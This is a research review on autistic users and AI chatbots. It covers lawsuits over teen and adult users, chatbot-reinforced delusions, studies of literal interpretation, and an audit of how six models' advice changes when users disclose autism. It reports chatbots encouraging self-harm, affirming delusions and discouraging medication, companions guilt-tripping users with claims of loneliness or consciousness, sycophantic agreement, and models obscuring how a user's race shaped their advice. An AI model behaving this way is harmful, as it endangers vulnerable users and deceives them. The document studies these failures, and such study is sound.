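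Videos of sobbing children show that some were very upset, but not how common that reaction was, since videos of children who reacted mildly were unlikely to become popular. In *I Don't Want You to Die*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) showed 72 American adults a compilation of such clips and asked who was responsible. Participants most often blamed the company, though many also named parents, developers, marketers or the government. They were about evenly divided on whether the service should have to continue. The survey measured adults' opinions about the children's distress and did not follow the children.

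Taking a companion away in a planned way can have some benefits. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Is Not Transfer*, studied 40 autistic children in China, aged 5 to 9, who already had a talking robot called Qrobot at home. They randomly assigned half the families to keep it and half to put it away for eight weeks. Children who kept the robot became less anxious, but those without it improved more in their motivation to socialise, understanding of emotions and empathy.

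This looks like displacement, but the groups differed in more than whether they had the robot. Of the 18 parents or guardians in the withdrawal group with analysable data, 11 reported doing more with their children, such as reading or playing outside. The children may have benefited from this extra attention. The adults who rated the children's motivation and empathy also knew whether the robot was still there. The researchers had warned families about possible distress and let them have the robot back afterwards, so the trial was very different from a company closing down.

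### Three lawsuits over autistic users

The most serious allegations against chatbot companies concern people who still had access to their chatbot. In three prominent lawsuits, the user was reportedly autistic.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, has said that he was diagnosed with mild Asperger's syndrome, which clinicians now class as autism, when he was younger. She sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024, alleging that the product had made her son dependent, drawn him into sexualised conversations and failed to protect him when he mentioned suicide.

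Character.AI expressed its condolences, announced new safety measures and argued in court that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output. Google denied having designed or run the app. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the output as protected speech. Judges assume the allegations are true when deciding whether claims can proceed, so the ruling did not establish that Character.AI had caused the death. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so no jury would decide whether it had.

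A Texas mother sued the same companies in December 2024 over her autistic 17-year-old son, identified in the complaint as J.F. She alleged that he had become withdrawn, lost weight and started having panic attacks after he began using Character.AI. By her account, characters encouraged him to harm himself and turned him against his parents, and one expressed sympathy for children who kill their parents. Character.AI declined to discuss the litigation and said it was building a safer model for teenagers. It later barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. The settlements reported in January 2026 also covered Texas litigation.

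Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old autistic man from Wisconsin, sued OpenAI in November 2025. He alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his belief that he had discovered a way to travel faster than light, and had reassured him when he wondered whether he was unwell. He spent 63 days in psychiatric hospitals between May and August 2025, and reported no earlier diagnosis of mental illness. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking, and said it was reviewing the complaint and that it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress. No court had tested Irwin's claims at that point.

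When Irwin's mother asked ChatGPT what had gone wrong, it replied that it had failed to interrupt what could resemble a manic episode. This reply is poor evidence because a language model writes a plausible answer to the question it gets, and asking what went wrong makes an admission more likely. The original conversations are much better evidence because they record what ChatGPT wrote at the time.

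### How a chatbot could strengthen a delusion

A delusion is a false belief that someone holds firmly despite strong evidence against it, and psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that often involves delusions. The press often calls cases like Irwin's "AI psychosis", but the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* notes that this is not a clinical diagnosis.

*Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) proposes a "delusional feedback loop" with four parts. A person is already vulnerable, for example because of mental illness, drug use or stress. They start talking to a chatbot that gives confident answers tailored to what they write. The chatbot affirms a distorted belief, and repeated conversations strengthen it.

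*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that fits this sequence. A 26-year-old woman with ADHD and no history of psychosis spent long nights talking to GPT-4o and came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through it. Her chat logs show that the chatbot encouraged the belief and told her, "You're not crazy." She recovered after a stay in hospital and antipsychotic medication, but had another episode three months later. By then she had stopped the medication and was still using AI.

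Repetition can strengthen a belief because a chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far. If it accepts in the evening that the brother may be sending signs, by midnight it can treat this as settled and discuss what the signs mean. The woman then has more reason to believe it, and her next message is more certain. A friend might interrupt this cycle by objecting, changing the subject or going to bed. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, add that chatbots make up facts, which can give a user false evidence for the belief. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users drifting towards delusion or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, rarely with a single tipping point.

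Most published cases have other possible causes. The table includes Shah and Morrin's (2026) report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, and two cases that Abesadze and colleagues summarise.

| Patient | Reported part played by AI | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, 26, with ADHD | Encouraged her belief about her brother | Prescribed stimulants, lack of sleep, depression and anxiety |
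| Man, 19, with social anxiety | Affirmed his delusions and his fear of medication | A first psychotic illness, isolation |
| Man, 41 | Long hours of work with AI tools | Earlier drug-induced psychosis, cannabis and steroids, lack of sleep |
| Man in his 30s | Supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice | Drug-induced mania |

The 19-year-old's case shows how a chatbot could prolong an illness it didn't cause. He called his chatbot Noah and considered it the only one who understood him. It told him "all chemicals are poisons", and he stopped taking his antipsychotic tablets, so the treatment seemed to have failed. He improved after doctors switched him to a long-acting injection, taught him about his illness and helped him rebuild contact with people. Because they did all of this at the same time, we can't tell how much of his improvement came from spending less time with Noah.

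The evidence for the loop is weaker than the review's abstract suggests. Its "35 reported instances" are 35 publications, including opinion articles, other reviews, research from before ChatGPT and studies of therapy chatbots that found benefits. Abesadze and colleagues do call the loop a hypothesis.

The strongest support in their review comes from a 2026 study by Moore and colleagues, who analysed 391,562 messages from users with delusional spirals. The chatbots often flattered these users, affirmed distorted beliefs and misrepresented themselves as sentient. But all these users had been harmed, so we can't tell from the study how many others received equally flattering replies without being harmed.

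### Are autistic people at special risk?

Abesadze and colleagues list autism among the vulnerabilities that recur in their sources. Their main evidence is a 2026 case series by Altinisik and colleagues of three autistic males, aged 30, 17 and 14, who had used ChatGPT or Character.AI intensively. One was hospitalized three times with mania and psychosis, one became severely depressed and harmed himself, and one died by suicide.

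The ages, products and outcomes in the series closely match those of Irwin, J.F. and Setzer. If they are the same people, the lawsuits and the medical literature describe the same cases, and treating them as separate evidence would count each case twice. The cases were also selected because the people were autistic, so the series can't show that autism made the harm more likely.

To estimate how much autism adds to the risk, we need to know what share of heavy chatbot users are autistic. The review includes a study of 36 cases reported in the media. If autism made no difference to the risk, we would expect fewer than one autistic person among the 36 if the share were 2%, and about seven if it were 20%. Nobody knows the true share, and autistic people may well be overrepresented among heavy users.

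Reporting could also distort the numbers in either direction. Lawyers have good reason to mention a child's autism, because it supports the argument that the company should have foreseen the danger. Journalists may also find that it makes the story more striking. But many autistic adults are undiagnosed, and reports about them would not mention autism.

Similar harm occurs in people with no reported autism. Drug use, lost sleep and earlier mental illness appear repeatedly across the cases. Two of the three autistic males were under 18, and the study of media cases found that severe outcomes were disproportionately common among adolescents, so age may matter more than autism in some cases.

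A higher risk for autistic people is still plausible. An autistic person who has few friends may have nobody to question a strange idea, and one who finds people exhausting may spend more hours with a chatbot. Some may also take a companion's claims about itself literally. Abesadze and colleagues list "impaired social reciprocity" and a tendency towards one-sided attachments as vulnerabilities. This places the difficulty entirely in the autistic person, which the double empathy problem gives us reason to doubt. The link between autistic traits and attachment to ChatGPT was also weak in the Italian survey.

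Researchers can look for harm in medical records instead of relying on lawyers or journalists. Aarhus University's *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness* describes a search of psychiatric records in one Danish region for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". The search found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have worsened their illness, most often through delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. It missed anyone whose clinician never asked about chatbots. If clinicians asked every patient, researchers could compare autistic and non-autistic patients who use chatbots equally often to see whether autistic patients are harmed more often.

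## When users take a companion's words literally

Literal interpretation means taking words at their stated meaning when the speaker meant something else. If autistic people do this more often than others, a companion's hints, jokes and figures of speech could be a particular risk for them. Psychologists have studied for about thirty years how autistic people understand such language. The experiments described here did not involve chatbots, so applying their findings to AI companions requires some inference.

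A sentence can also mislead a user who understands it perfectly. Someone who believes a chatbot's "I love you" has understood the words correctly but trusted them too much. This differs from taking a figure of speech literally, as when someone reads "my door is always open" and asks which door. Experiments on figurative language measure how often people misread it, and provide little evidence about whom they trust.

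### Metaphors and general language ability

*Making Sense of the Word and the World* (Kalandadze, 2019) combined 41 studies of how well autistic and non-autistic people understand figurative language such as metaphor and irony. Autistic participants scored 0.57 standard deviations lower on average, a medium-sized difference. In a separate analysis of 14 studies of metaphor alone, the gap was 0.63 standard deviations.

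Much of this gap may come from general language ability. People who have trouble with vocabulary or grammar also have trouble with metaphors, whether or not they are autistic. In the studies that matched the two groups on these skills, the gap was small and not statistically significant. Kalandadze and colleagues also tested 28 autistic and 31 non-autistic young people aged 10 to 16. The gap in understanding metaphors fell from 0.66 to 0.32 after they adjusted for language ability. The remaining gap was not significant, but 59 people would usually be too few to detect a real difference of that size.

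Another meta-analysis, *Metaphor processing in autism*, seems to contradict this. It covered 15 studies that matched participants on age and IQ, and still found a medium-to-large gap, although the gap was smaller among people with better verbal skills. The two results may be compatible. Kalandadze argues that an IQ score can hide language difficulties, so groups with the same IQ could still differ in how well they understand ordinary sentences.

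Language ability probably doesn't explain everything, though. Wilson and Bishop's *Stage 2 registered report* (2022) tested how well 102 autistic and 109 non-autistic adults understood implied meaning. Participants watched short videos in which one character asked a question and another answered indirectly. In one video, the first character asked, "Did you hear what the police said?" and the second replied, "There were lots of trains going past." Participants had to say whether the second character had heard the police.

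The autistic adults did as well as the others on a grammar test and knew more synonyms, but scored lower on implied meaning (d = 0.46). In an earlier study, *Judging meaning* (2020), Wilson and Bishop also found that autistic adults had a better vocabulary but more difficulty with implied meaning.

In practice the gap was small. Of the 40 indirect answers, autistic adults understood 35.8 on average, missing about 11%, and non-autistic adults understood 37.3, missing about 7%. A few autistic participants missed many more. A company that wants to protect users from misunderstandings should probably worry more about those few, and about the answers that even non-autistic adults missed, than about the difference between the averages.

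The gap after adjusting for language ability matters for knowing whether autism itself causes the difficulty. The unadjusted gap matters too, because an autistic user who misses a warning because of a language difficulty is in as much danger as one who misses it for any other reason. *Communication in Autistic Adults* (de Marchena, Cuneo and colleagues, 2025) reports that 46% of autistic adults who were fluent enough to answer questions about themselves screened positive for developmental language disorder.

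### Irony, requests and hints

Irony in speech often depends on tone of voice. Nuber, Jacob and colleagues (2018), in *Attenuated impression of irony*, found that autistic adults were less likely than others to perceive irony when a speaker's words and tone did not match. Typed messages have no tone of voice, so this difficulty may matter less with a text-based companion. In *An Eye Tracker Study on the Understanding of Implicitness*, 20 autistic and 20 non-autistic adults understood written irony about equally well, but the autistic readers spent longer reading and rereading, which a chat window gives them time to do.

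However, some experiments may have made irony look easier to understand than it is. *Pragmatics as Metacognitive Control* points out that participants who only have to choose between a literal and an ironic meaning can succeed by rejecting the literal one, without working out what the speaker wanted to say.

Autistic people seem to have little trouble with common indirect requests. According to the review *Language in autism*, several researchers have argued this about questions such as "Can you pass me the salt?", which everybody learns to treat as requests. Kissine, Cano-Chervel and colleagues (2015), in *Children with Autism Understand Indirect Speech Acts*, found that autistic children aged 7 to 12 could also treat an ordinary statement as an instruction to dress a Mr Potato Head toy. But the study included only 15 autistic children and compared them with non-autistic children aged about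 three. Ponciano, Vicente and colleagues, in *Making beds and dying of boredom literally*, list two older studies with the opposite result.

Hints have no standard wording to learn. *Understanding indirect requests for information in high-functioning autism* gives the example "I forgot their address", which can be a request for the address or just a remark. The reader has to use the context to decide which it is.

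Wilson and Bishop suspected that autistic people understand many hints but don't trust their own interpretation. In an earlier experiment, autistic adults had been much more likely than others to answer "don't know" when asked about an implied meaning, but they got most of those questions right when that option was removed. The 2022 study did not support the idea that confidence was the main problem, because autistic participants' confidence and accuracy were lower by about the same amount. Both groups gave a definite "yes" or "no" to only about half of the questions, so most people seem to find hints uncertain.

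### Claims of love or consciousness

In an invented example, a user tells her companion that she is going camping for a week without her phone. The companion replies, "I'll be so lonely without you. Please don't leave me here." She feels guilty and stays at home.

Real companions have produced similar messages. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) describes reports of companions that said they were hurt or afraid when users stopped talking to them or deleted their accounts. It also quotes a Replika user who wrote, "I know this is an AI", but still worried about what would happen to the companion if they could no longer talk to it. A person can therefore feel responsible for a chatbot while understanding what it is.

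Companies sometimes make such claims themselves. Scientific American quotes the website of the companion app Paradot as promising avatars with their "own memories, own emotions, and own consciousness". The company presented this as fact, so someone who believed it would not be misreading a figure of speech.

The direct evidence about autistic users comes from individual accounts. Andrea, the autistic Replika user who grieved for Xander, called their relationship a real friendship, but a person can value a friendship with a chatbot without believing it is conscious. Knox and colleagues' argument is conceptual and is not specific to autistic users. The idea that autistic users are more likely to believe a companion's declarations of love is therefore an inference, and research on metaphors gives it only weak support.

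### Sycophantic agreement

Suppose a man writes to his AI companion, "My flatmate slammed the door this morning. She hates me, doesn't she?" The companion answers, "It makes sense that you feel that way." The reply only acknowledges his feelings, but he takes it as confirmation that she hates him and stops speaking to his flatmate.

Ma and colleagues argue that when ChatGPT accepts a user's speculation without objecting, autistic people who tend to interpret language literally may treat the speculation as fact. The users they quote on this risk don't describe doing so. One warns others that "ChatGPT is coded to agree with you", which shows a good understanding of sycophancy. Another had ChatGPT write a questionnaire based on the diagnostic criteria for autism, and felt that it confirmed "without a shadow of a doubt" that they were autistic. This is closer to the researchers' concern, but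 it shows strong trust in ChatGPT rather than literal interpretation, and the user may well have been right.

Literal interpretation could explain why the man mistakes sympathy for agreement. It can't explain much of the harm from sycophancy in general, because a sycophantic chatbot often states its agreement outright. If the companion had written "Yes, she hates you", everyone would have understood it the same way, and skill at interpreting metaphors would not have protected a user who had no reason to doubt the chatbot.

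### Hints instead of clear safety advice

Now imagine a user who writes, "I haven't slept for four days and I can't see the point of anything." The companion replies, "That sounds so hard. You might want to talk to someone." The user answers, "I am talking to someone." (This exchange is invented too.)

Literal interpretation is most clearly relevant here. The user has to work out that the companion is giving advice, that "someone" means a doctor or a crisis line and not the companion, and that calling today is better than calling next month. The companion would be clearer if it asked directly about suicidal thoughts and told the user whom to contact and when.

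Wilson and Bishop's results suggest that autistic users would miss such hints slightly more often than others. But their participants were calm and judging other people's conversations, whereas a user in crisis has to interpret a message about their own life. Distress might make hints harder for everyone to understand, or a user might pay more attention because the message is personal.

Practitioners in Carik and colleagues' study found chatbots' advice too vague for many autistic clients, but this finding doesn't show how autistic users themselves would understand the advice. *Methodological insights from the inside*, a paper by autistic researchers about interviews, describes a related problem. When asked "How do you feel?", an autistic person may wonder why they are being asked and whether the question is only a polite phrase. A companion that checks on a user with this question might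 not find out that they are in danger.

Unclear advice can confuse people with other conditions as well. *The suitability and acceptability of a co-designed prototype psychoeducational activity book* reports how children and young people reacted to a support booklet for autistic children. Six of them, all with ADHD or awaiting an assessment for it, thought "energy" meant physical energy when the word referred to mental energy. One could not see why sitting in a quiet room would give them more energy.

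### Role-play that looks like fact

A companion can also continue a story after the user has returned to real life. In a final invented example, a woman has spent several evenings writing a detective story with her companion. One night she mentions she has been getting nasty emails at work. The companion, still playing the detective, replies, "I've traced them. Your manager is behind it all." She believes it has really investigated the emails.

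One autistic participant briefly believed that Kuki's apparent account of abuse was real, but a single case cannot show whether autistic people make this mistake more often than other people. The lawsuits over autistic teenagers also concern fictional characters, but a character can encourage self-harm even when the user knows the character is invented.

Recognising role-play is a little like recognising irony, because the reader has to notice that the words are not meant sincerely. Some autistic users might find this harder, but the experiment on written irony gives little reason to expect a large difference. Irony also usually contains a clue that it isn't sincere, whereas the detective's message contains none, so it could fool almost anyone who had forgotten about the story.

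### When chatbots are easier to understand

Some autistic people find a chatbot's language clearer than human conversation. One user quoted by Ma and colleagues calls ChatGPT "the first place that thinks in a way we do". Elías López, the autistic data analyst who practised conversations on Paradot, occasionally feels attracted to his companions, but says the predictable way they respond "breaks the bubble". Noticing a repeated pattern may protect him better than being able to infer unstated meaning would.

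A chatbot also makes it easier to ask what something means. According to de Marchena and colleagues, autistic people often consider it polite to ask questions to check that they have understood, but non-autistic people may find this rude or see it as a challenge to their authority. A user can ask a companion "Do you mean that I should call a doctor?" without worrying about giving offence. This helps only if the user notices that the message might contain a hint.

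Many autistic people handle figurative language well. One told researchers they had "memorized so many idioms and metaphors" that they translated them instantly. *Shutdowns Are Like You're Stuck on the Blue Screen of Death* takes its title from an autistic person's metaphor, and cites two studies in which autistic participants invented more creative metaphors than comparable non-autistic people. A companion that avoided every figure of speech could seem patronising to them. The case for literal wording is stronger in safety advice, because a misunderstanding could cause serious harm and a metaphor adds little to an instruction to call a doctor.

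### An experiment with explicit and indirect messages

*From chat to change* recommends less ambiguous wording for autistic users and calls for experiments on how chatbots should talk, but presents no data of its own. Wilson and Bishop's experiment is a useful model for such work because it included both indirect and explicit answers. But the explicit answers came from different conversations than the indirect ones, and many tested whether people recognised "maybe" as an answer. The results therefore can't show how much easier rewriting a particular message makes it to understand.

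A better test would present the same message in two forms. Researchers could write several pairs for each way in which a companion might mislead, such as these invented ones:

| Indirect message | Explicit message | Question for participants |
|---|---|---|
| "I'll be lonely until you're back." | "I'm a program, and I won't feel lonely while you're away." | Will the companion feel lonely? |
| "It makes sense that you feel that way." | "I understand why you're upset, but I don't know whether she dislikes you." | Has the companion confirmed that she dislikes you? |
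| "Doctors can help with sleep, and yours is open today." | "Call your doctor today about your sleep." | What does the companion want you to do, and when? |
| "I've traced the emails." | "In our story, my detective has traced the emails." | Has anyone traced real emails? |

Each participant would read half of the messages in one form and half in the other, assigned at random. Both versions of the safety advice should recommend the same action at the same time. Otherwise, the explicit version might work better only because it contains more information. Researchers should also measure language ability, confidence and reading time. Kalandadze's review suggests that autistic participants may do worst when they have to explain a meaning aloud, so the test should combine open questions with multiple-choice questions with more than two options.

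An autistic user may understand "Call your doctor today" and still not call, because phone calls are exhausting. The researchers could test whether users act on what the companion says with a harmless task, such as booking their next session by six o'clock. They could count how many participants book after the companion hints at the deadline and how many book after it gives a clear instruction, and offer half of the participants a way to book in writing.

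If literal interpretation is a particular risk for autistic users, explicit wording should improve their understanding more than other people's, especially for safety advice. If misunderstanding depends mainly on general language ability, people with weaker language skills should benefit most, whether or not they are autistic. If everyone benefits equally, companies would have a good reason to write clearly for all users but no reason to make a special version for autistic users. Autistic and non-autistic users may differ little in whether they believe a companion loves them, even if they differ in how well they understand hints, because that belief depends more on trust.

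Such an experiment would need about 600 participants, half of them autistic, if each saw only one form of wording. That would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect if explicit wording completely removed a gap as large as the one Wilson and Bishop found. Showing everyone both forms would reduce the number needed. The researchers would also need to recruit beyond the usual volunteers, since about 70% of Wilson and Bishop's autistic participants had a degree or were studying for one. People with an intellectual disability or limited language may have the most difficulty with hints, and they would need a version of the test they could use.

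## How chatbots' advice changes when a user discloses autism

Some autistic people tell a chatbot that they are autistic because they hope for advice that suits them better. Researchers can use an audit to measure how this disclosure affects the advice. They ask a model the same question many times and change one detail, such as whether the user mentions being autistic. They need many answers because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. If the advice differs consistently over hundreds of answers, the changed detail is almost certainly the reason.

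### An audit with 345,000 answers

Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, audited the social advice of six models: Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3. They started with 12 common stereotypes about autistic people, such as that they are introverted, obsessive, dangerous or uninterested in romance. For each stereotype, they wrote an everyday dilemma with two reasonable options. For introversion, a user who feels drained after work asks whether to join colleagues for drinks or go home and rest. Each model then wrote 20 variations of each dilemma, for a total of 120 scenarios per stereotype.

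Before mentioning autism, the team tested whether the stereotyped traits changed the models' advice. The user in each scenario claimed either a trait or its opposite, such as being introverted or extroverted. If a model gave both users the same advice, the scenario could not be used to tell whether the model assumed that autistic people are introverted. The advice differed significantly in 64 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype. The scenarios about being mean worked worst, with a clear difference in only two models.

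The researchers then compared users who said they were autistic, in one of five phrasings, with users who said nothing about it. Every model answered every scenario ten times in each of four conditions (trait, opposite trait, autism and no disclosure), for a total of about 345,000 answers. Each time, the model had to choose option A or B and give a reason.

To express the size of a change, Wohn and colleagues took the difference between the two rates and divided it by the larger one:

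gap = |rate with disclosure − rate without disclosure| ÷ the larger of the two rates

Claude 3.5 Haiku advised declining a social invitation in 74.3% of answers (892 of 1,200) when the user disclosed autism and in 15.5% (186 of 1,200) when the user did not. The difference is 58.8 percentage points. Dividing it by the rate with disclosure gives a relative gap of 0.79.

Percentages are easier to compare than the formula's gaps, which depend on which option we count. In the same answers, Claude recommends that the user join the colleagues 25.7% of the time with disclosure and 84.5% without, which gives a gap of only 0.70. The formula also exaggerates changes in rare advice. A rise from 1% to 2% gives a gap of 0.50, while a rise from 50% to 75% gives a gap of 0.33.

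### Staying home and sticking with the familiar

Disclosure significantly changed the advice in 36 of the 72 combinations. If disclosure made no difference, chance would produce about four such results. Most of the changes concerned four stereotypes, shown in the table. The middle columns show the published counts added up across all six models, and the last column shows the model whose advice changed by the most percentage points.

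| Cautious advice | Without disclosure | With disclosure | Largest change in one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline a social invitation | 35% | 74% | Claude 3.5 Haiku, 15.5% to 74.3% |
| Choose a favourite over something new | 42% | 82% | Llama-4-Scout, 24% to 79% |
| Stay home instead of going on a date | 34% | 46% | Llama-4-Scout, 49% to 69% |
| Let it go instead of confronting someone | 36% | 43% | Claude 3.5 Haiku, 35% to 48% |

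Disclosing autism had a very large effect on the models' advice about invitations and familiar choices, a moderate effect on advice about dates and a small effect on advice about confrontations. All six models shifted significantly on invitations and familiar choices, and five of the six did on each of the other two topics. For comparison, disclosure hardly affected whether the models advised users to tell an awkward truth, correct a colleague's mistake or give up on a hard problem.

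Wohn and colleagues describe the overall pattern as avoidance, which clearly fits the results for invitations and dates but fits the others less well. In the original dilemma about familiar choices, the user is deciding whether to suggest a favourite film to friends or go along with a friend's suggestion. Suggesting the favourite avoids novelty, but it is also the more assertive choice. When users disclosed autism, GPT-4o-mini also became more likely to tell them to demand that a colleague stop an annoying habit (80%, compared with 71% without disclosure) and to push for an unusual idea in a group project.

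### Stereotypes explain only part of the change

If Claude recommends staying home because it assumes that autistic people are introverted, then "I am autistic" should change its advice in much the same way as "I am introverted", with large changes in the same scenarios. Wohn and colleagues tested this by correlating the two changes in advice across the 120 scenarios for each stereotype.

The correlations were mostly weak. Averaged over the 12 stereotypes, the lowest were 0.01 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama, and the highest was 0.33 for DeepSeek, which accounts for only about 11% of the variation. A few correlations for individual stereotypes were much stronger, such as 0.55 for Claude in the scenarios about introversion and 0.60 for Gemini in those about obsessiveness. Noise may partly explain the weak correlations, since each scenario's rate is based on only ten answers and can easily shift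 by 10 or 20 percentage points by chance.

The raw counts give better reasons to doubt that stereotyped traits explain everything. Five of the six models advised declining invitations more often when users said they were autistic than when they called themselves "introverted" or used a similar word, so disclosure did more than make these models treat the user as an introvert. The confrontation scenarios were designed to test the stereotype that autistic people are dangerous. In them, Llama and DeepSeek recommended confronting the other person more often when users called themselves dangerous instead of calm, but less often when users said they were autistic. These two models were evidently not treating autistic users as dangerous.

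The models may instead have treated autism as a general reason for caution. Wohn and colleagues also suggest sycophancy, because the models often gave the advice that a stereotypical autistic person would want to hear. The audit can't separate these explanations. It also didn't test how the models respond when users mention a fact that should make no difference, such as being left-handed. Some of the change could come from mentioning any personal attribute just before a question, which implies that the attribute matters to the answer.

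### A model's picture of autistic students

A simulation with GPT-4o-mini, one of the six audited models, supports the idea that models associate autism with a need for protection. In *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations*, Park, Beltran and colleagues (2026) had the model play four college students with an afternoon to finish a group assignment. One student in each run was autistic, and the others knew it. Each character was autistic in 30 of the 120 runs, so that differences in personality or field of study would not distort the comparison. After each conversation between two students, the model answered questions from both students' points of view.

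The model's simulated non-autistic students reported difficulties after 58% of conversations with an autistic partner and 43% of those with a non-autistic one. This difference alone doesn't establish bias, because real pairs of autistic and non-autistic people also tend to have less rapport. The results on who had to adapt are more revealing. The non-autistic students said in 77% of cases that they had treated their partner differently because of autism, and described being patient, offering reassurance and checking on the partner's progress. The autistic students said they had adapted to their non-autistic partners in only 39% of cases, but reported difficulties with them in 76%. They also rated their treatment by these partners at 9.2 out of 10, and the model often described them as grateful.

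Park and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini portrays autistic people as socially dependent. In the model's stories, the group works well if the non-autistic students are considerate enough, and the autistic student does little to resolve misunderstandings. Given the double empathy problem, we would expect both sides to adapt.

The numbers probably overstate how often the model would bring up such ideas unprompted, because several questions asked directly whether autism had affected how the students treated each other. Writing about a fictional student is also different from advising a real user. But a model that describes autistic students as easily overwhelmed could plausibly tell an autistic user to skip the drinks. Mistaken beliefs about autism could also contribute to such advice. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) reports that language models endorsed myths about autism more often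 than people did. The models were good at rejecting medical myths but worse at rejecting myths about autistic people's social and emotional lives.

### Affirming or infantilising

Wohn and colleagues showed some of their results to 11 autistic adults in the United States, aged 22 to 65 and all formally diagnosed. Wohn, who is also autistic, interviewed them over Zoom. Each participant saw three charts showing how disclosure changed the models' choices, and three pairs of longer answers written with and without disclosure.

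They disagreed strongly about the cautious advice. One was furious that a model had discouraged an autistic user from asking someone out, and said such advice "could have really negative effects on the person". Another thought the same advice made some sense. A third appreciated the caution and did not want to be "pushed into something that would lead to burnout". A fourth accepted that the advice kept people safe but said, "It's not helping you be you." Sometimes the same person found the advice helpful in one situation and patronising in another.

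Participants were more positive about the style of the answers. Several liked that disclosure seemed to produce more specific suggestions and clearer steps. Some found the tone clinical, and the Spock remark in the paper's title responded to one especially cold reply. Most participants, including some of the harshest critics, said they would tell a chatbot about their autism if they wanted social advice, and only one would not.

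The models' explanations also softened people's judgements. One participant assumed from a chart that the model had been condescending, but judged it less harshly after reading its stated concern for the autistic user's comfort. This is a little worrying, because the stated reason may not be what produced the recommendation, and a real user would see the considerate reason without the chart. Wohn makes a similar point in PsyPost's account of the study, saying that AI is "very good at seeming reliable".

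The researchers chose the examples themselves, and two of the 11 participants had never used a chatbot.

### Personalisation or stereotyping

A chatbot that ignored disclosure would have a gap of zero in every scenario, but it would also withhold help the user had asked for. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 disabled adults in the United States. One participant, a power wheelchair user, had told an assistant about having muscular dystrophy. When this participant later mentioned feeling unwell, the assistant suggested getting up and taking a walk.

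The same person also had the opposite problem. After they mentioned that caregivers help them in the morning, the assistant ended every evening reminder to drink water by advising them to have a caregiver loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver was there. Only one of the 12 participants reported autism or another form of neurodivergence, but an autistic user could easily run into both problems. A chatbot might recommend a crowded bar to someone who has said that noise is painful, then bring up noise when the same person asks for help with a tax form.

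A chatbot's use of a disclosure is especially risky when it turns a fact about a group into advice for one person. A participant in Wohn and colleagues' study said of this kind of advice, "It takes a statistic and smears it across everybody." Suppose that 70 of 100 autistic employees would be better off going home after a tiring day, and the other 30 would be glad they had joined their colleagues. A chatbot that knows only that they are autistic will be right most often if it tells all 100 to go home, but it will then be wrong for the same 30 people every time.

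Facts about autistic people as a group can support conflicting advice. When likeable colleagues invite an autistic person out, the effort of masking is a reason to go home, but loneliness is a reason to accept. The audited models' advice mostly reflected only the first reason.

Keeping a diagnosis private may not fully prevent chatbots from changing their advice. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) found that chatbots gave racially stereotyped recommendations both when users stated their race and when they only hinted at it. When users asked about the influence of race, the chatbots' answers obscured it. An autistic user who mentions a favourite autism forum might likewise get different advice without knowing why.

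### What a correct change would look like

An audit measures whether disclosing autism changes the advice, but not which advice is better. The advice given without disclosure isn't necessarily right. When users who felt drained didn't mention autism, Claude told them to go for drinks 84.5% of the time, which may have been too pushy for many non-autistic people as well.

The audit made the models choose between declining and joining, which might have ruled out a good answer. A thoughtful friend might suggest going for an hour, sitting at the quiet end of the table and telling the others beforehand about leaving at seven. This advice would fit neither option, but it would use what the friend knows about autism to make the evening easier and still leave the decision to the person asking.

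One way to judge a change in advice is to replace the diagnosis with the need it is supposed to stand for. If a user writes that loud bars give them a headache, the chatbot should take this into account whether or not they are autistic. But if they write only that they are autistic and the chatbot tells them to stay home, it is guessing at a need they haven't mentioned. Some disabled people already state their needs directly. When Taheri and colleagues asked 12 participants about disclosure, six first described giving the assistant an instruction, such as to avoid unnecessary punctuation because they use a screen reader.

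This approach doesn't work for everyone. A woman who was diagnosed last month may mention autism because she doesn't yet know which of her difficulties are related to it. The chatbot could ask her one question, such as whether it's the noise or the company that tires her, or state its assumption so that she can correct it ("If noise is the problem, you could suggest a quieter place"). Wohn and colleagues point out that a long list of questions would make getting advice a chore.

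Whether the change serves the user's considered interests also depends on its effects over time. Skipping drinks once is harmless, but if the chatbot advises it every Friday, the user may eventually stop getting invitations, even though no single answer would look like a mistake. To find out, we would have to ask autistic users what they did with the advice and whether they were glad of it months later.

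The general public may be poor judges of whether a change in advice is fair. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026), 500 American adults compared cases in which a model playing people from different groups had made stereotyped choices, and picked the ones that most needed review. Participants objected to some stereotypes but accepted others that matched their own expectations. Many people would probably think it natural for an autistic person to stay home. Wohn and colleagues note that nobody has yet collected a large dataset in which both autistic and non-autistic people rate chatbot answers.

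### Evidence from newer models

All six models in the audit date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and companies have since replaced them with much more capable ones. Nobody seems to have repeated the audit or the student simulation on models from 2026, so we don't know whether current chatbots still tell autistic users to stay home so often.

Making models more capable has not by itself removed stereotypes. Alexander and colleagues, whose participants judged GPT-5.4's choices, found 506 everyday situations in which the model chose differently depending on the race, gender or politics of the person it was playing. They did not test autism, and because they searched deliberately for such situations, the number doesn't show how common these are.

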